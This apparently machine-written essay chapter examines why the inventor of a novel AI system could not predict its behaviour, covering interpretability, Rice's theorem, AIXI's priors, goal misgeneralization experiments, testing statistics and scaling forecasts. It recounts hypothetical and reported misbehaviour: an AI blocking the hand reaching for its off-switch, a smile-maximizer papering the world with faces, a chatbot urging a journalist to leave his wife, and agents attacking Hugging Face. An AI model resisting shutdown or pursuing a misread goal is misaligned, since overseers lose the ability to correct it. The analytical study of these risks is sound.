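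The bank's programmers could have explained every step of the learning procedure and shown that race wasn't among the inputs. To find the problem, they would have had to test the finished program or examine what it had learned, and a short learning algorithm doesn't make that any easier. The more a system learns from experience, the less its designer can tell about it from the algorithm alone.

Researchers have made some progress in looking inside AI systems. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found millions of recognizable concepts in one of the company's language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that concept, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation. But the team said it had found only a fraction of the model's concepts. The inventor of a new kind of system would have to develop her own tools for examining it, unless the principle also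 revealed how the system stores what it learns.

### A winner whose moves nobody can predict

In 2008 Yudkowsky used chess to explain how a person can predict the result of intelligent behaviour without predicting the behaviour. Chess ratings make the point exact. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player can expect to score 91%, and with 800 points, 99%. The weaker player can thus be almost certain of losing. But he can't say which of about thirty legal moves his opponent will choose next. If he always could, he could choose the same moves himself and would be just as strong.

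The inventor is in a similar position. If she has good reason to believe that her system is extremely capable, she can predict that it will reach its goal, but this helps only if she knows the goal. In a variant of chess where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, equally skilful play leads to the opposite ending. She also can't tell how the system will reach its goal. Someone who wants a chess program to win without losing its knights can't infer from its rating that it will keep them. Likewise, the inventor can't infer from her system's capability that it will avoid the side effects that worried Tallinn.

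The 2013 group also discussed Deep Blue. Steinhardt pointed out that people couldn't fully follow its reasoning but were still confident that it wouldn't build an army of tiny robots. Yudkowsky said this was because it dealt only with the chessboard and wasn't powerful enough to reason about anything else. Both were describing a limit on what the system could do, whatever move it chose. Such a limit is much harder to find for a system that is useful because it can deal with everything.

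### What no general test can establish

A checker that reported whether a program would ever do a particular thing would help the inventor, but no such checker can work for all programs. The mathematician Henry Rice published a proof of this in 1953. His result follows from Turing's proof about programs that never stop.

Suppose someone had a perfect test for whether a program will ever send an email. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P with email disabled and then sends one email. The new program would send an email only if P stopped, so the test would reveal whether P stops. Turing showed that no test can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends his result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

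The inventor needs to check only one program, and she can write it to be easy to check. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The work took roughly twenty person-years. But a learning system's behaviour depends mostly on its learned content, which nobody writes to be easy to check. Testing every possible input is also infeasible, since even a 100-bit input has about 10³⁰ possible values.

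Proofs also cover only what someone has specified. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky asked for a design that would let people switch an AI off. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand steps and always stops when it reads a 1. It is easy to prove that the program will stop, but Yudkowsky objected that the proof covers only the machine the AI is running on. An AI whose goal is to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks will build a shorter one if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to block a hand it sees reaching for the button. If it does, the program never reads a 1. Steinhardt agreed that an AI of that kind would block the hand, and Yudkowsky said he didn't know how to design one that wouldn't.

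### A perfect agent with bad habits

Even with a complete theory of ideal behaviour, we may not be able to predict what a system will do. An example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter calls more of a formal definition than an algorithm in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). He proved that no other agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argues that this guarantees little on Earth, and he wouldn't advise anyone to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's self-driving car starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads, so it could drive better than AIXI even though it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

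In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that every possible way of behaving meets the same standard of optimality, because for any behaviour there is some environment that rewards it and punishes all others. They also showed that AIXI's behaviour can depend almost entirely on its prior, the weights it gives to possible environments before it has seen anything, and therefore on the programming language used to define those weights.

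One of their priors makes AIXI obey an arbitrary rule to avoid punishment. In this example, the agent guesses a series of binary digits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. It starts with a rule that gets only every third digit right. Its prior puts nearly all the weight on two possible worlds. In the ordinary world, it can guess as it likes. The other world looks exactly the same until the agent breaks the rule, after which it gets no more rewards. Suppose the punishing world has 100 times the weight of the ordinary one.

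| | Reward per guess in the ordinary world (weight 1/101) | Reward per guess in the punishing world (weight 100/101) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | about 0.33 |
| Break it and guess perfectly | 1 | 0 | about 0.01 |

AIXI therefore never breaks the rule, though it would get half the digits right by tossing a coin. It also never discovers its mistake, because the two worlds look different only after it breaks the rule. Solomonoff's predictor recovers from a bad choice of language after a limited number of errors because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

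Leike and Hutter regard the languages behind their examples as unnatural, and nobody would choose such a prior by accident. They also mention that making the agent explore more than its own estimates justify would partly remedy the problem. But in some situations the agent would then have to take actions that, given what it has learned, are probably very damaging or dangerous.

The inventor of a working system would at least know which starting assumptions she had chosen. An outsider who obtained the formula without those assumptions could completely misjudge how the system would behave. To predict its behaviour, even the inventor would need to know how her assumptions affect it, and that connection may be much less obvious than in a world with two possibilities.

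### Whether past tests still apply

If theory doesn't settle what a system will do, the inventor can test it. The 2013 group disagreed about how much she could learn from that. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees as long as every trial was like a draw from the same barrel. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next trial fails after n successes and no failures as

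1 / (n + 2)

if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. After a thousand successes, this is about one in a thousand. But Yudkowsky thought that ten thousand trials in a simulation followed by one in the real world didn't meet that condition. A system that became superintelligent would have options it had never had in any test.

He gave the example of an AI that makes people smile. At first, it can do this only by making them happy, so its programmers see ten thousand good results. Once it is powerful enough to cover the world in pictures of smiling faces, it does that instead, still pursuing the same goal.

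Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. He argued that the world changes constantly, so a system that couldn't handle change would fail long before it became superintelligent. He compared it with the brain, in which hardly any decision depends on a single small part. Amodei thought that an AI that could make people happy would need to understand in detail what causes smiles, and he found it odd that such an AI would have so crude a goal.

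Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and smiles perfectly well, but the programmers had misunderstood its goal from the start. He thought that facts correct mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. If an AI believes that things fall upwards, its predictions soon fail. If a tenth of its goals are wrong, nothing it observes will show that they are wrong.

Lauro Langosco and his colleagues published a small test of this in 2022. They trained an AI on a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles on the way. It had kept its skill, as Steinhardt would expect, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended. The problem became much rarer when they put the coin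 elsewhere in a small share of the training levels. This supports Steinhardt's view that experience of change makes a system robust, but the method works only for changes that trainers can show the system in advance, and they can't give it practice at being in charge of the world.

The group came closest to agreement on the importance of understanding what a system is doing inside. Yudkowsky said that if building a safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see this more easily. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of their debate. They still disagreed about whether developers would try to understand their systems. Yudkowsky said researchers first look for a method that works, and if it is hard to understand, they give up trying and use it anyway. Steinhardt thought that getting a system to work and understanding it went together, since nobody can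 fix a program's faults without some idea of what it is doing. A lone researcher would have even more reason than a company to fix faults, but she would be the only person looking for them.

### No weaker versions to learn from

When a technology arrives gradually, people learn from the failures of its early versions. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The incident did little harm, and other developers could read about it.

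Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he would be much more optimistic if he expected AI disasters to grow in size slowly enough for people to plot them on neat charts. He didn't expect this, because he thought a self-improving AI would cause new kinds of problems. Tallinn wrote in 2011 that a hard takeoff is dangerous because nobody can correct or reverse it.

If a lone researcher's system appeared suddenly, the public would have no such chart. She might have a short one, because she would probably have built smaller versions. But if Byrnes is right that early versions would do nothing impressive, she could learn little from their failures about a system that could outwit people.

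Nor could she make up for this by testing the finished system. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

at the usual 95% level of confidence. A thousand tests would thus leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%. If the system then took 100,000 actions, it could fail 300 times without contradicting anything she had seen, even if every action were just like the tests. To bring the limit down to one in a million, she would need three million tests. Hundreds of millions of people try out the large companies' chatbots every week, and they complain loudly when something goes wrong.

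### Systems built by scale

Developers of large language models can make one type of forecast well. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

Such forecasts need careful preparation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked whether their losses predicted those of larger models. With only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no regular pattern. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it gave accurate predictions. Small models are more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that none of four random combinations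 comes close is therefore 0.921⁴, or about 72%, for the smaller model and 27% for the larger.

A lone researcher could afford this kind of work at the smallest size. Each of those models trained in less than an hour on one chip, so 256 of them would cost under $800 at $3 an hour. Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors add up when someone extends the curve to much larger models. They also studied a well-known design, and nobody knows whether a new principle would produce equally regular curves.

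The abilities people want from a system are harder to forecast than its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines an earlier study of 46 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, it jumped suddenly, bounced around, got worse or showed no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered. Performance on one test of common sense followed a clean trend in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. The data came from only two projects, and Lourie, Hu and Cho think better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

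Some of the jumps have a simple explanation. Suppose that a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily at each step, but someone who counts only completed tasks sees it jump from nearly useless to reliable. Other jumps remain even when researchers score the task differently.

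A company that is catching up can avoid part of this problem by looking at a rival's model to learn what its own next model will be able to do. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence for this: models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. The inventor of the first system at a new level can't use this method, because there is no other system to look at.

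Forecasters outside AI companies have often underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI performance on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records gave it 2%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged from recent test results that its typical expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

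None of these methods predicts what a system will choose to do. OpenAI didn't foresee its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but it had weeks of warning signs, and outside investigators could study what happened. An inventor who built a system from a general principle might understand it well enough to design better limits on its conduct, but the rest of the world would have neither her understanding nor the warning signs.

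### What happens in the world

The effects of any powerful system depend on more than the system. Physicists have known the equations that govern the air since the nineteenth century, but nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead in detail, because small errors grow. If errors double at a steady rate, then

extra days of forecast = days per doubling × log₂( improvement in measurement )

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend a forecast by only about twenty days. A superhuman predictor would face the same problem wherever small causes have large effects, because a better method can't make up for missing measurements. It could still predict many things better than people do.

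Unlike the weather, people respond to predictions, which makes their behavior harder to predict. Suppose the main road to the airport takes 30 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every hundred cars on it. An app that sends one driver down the empty side road saves her 20 minutes. If it sends 3,000 drivers, each takes 40 minutes, 10 more than on the main road. The app must therefore predict the effects of its own advice and that of any competing apps.

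A lone researcher could avoid some of this by keeping her predictions secret, as an investor does. Secrecy works for small trades, but if she tried to control a government, ministers and generals would start acting in ways they never had before. Her system would have learned from how people behaved before anyone had such a system. This is the change of circumstances that worried Yudkowsky. A company that sells a slightly better model every few months also changes how people behave, but it can train each new model on how they adjusted to the last one.
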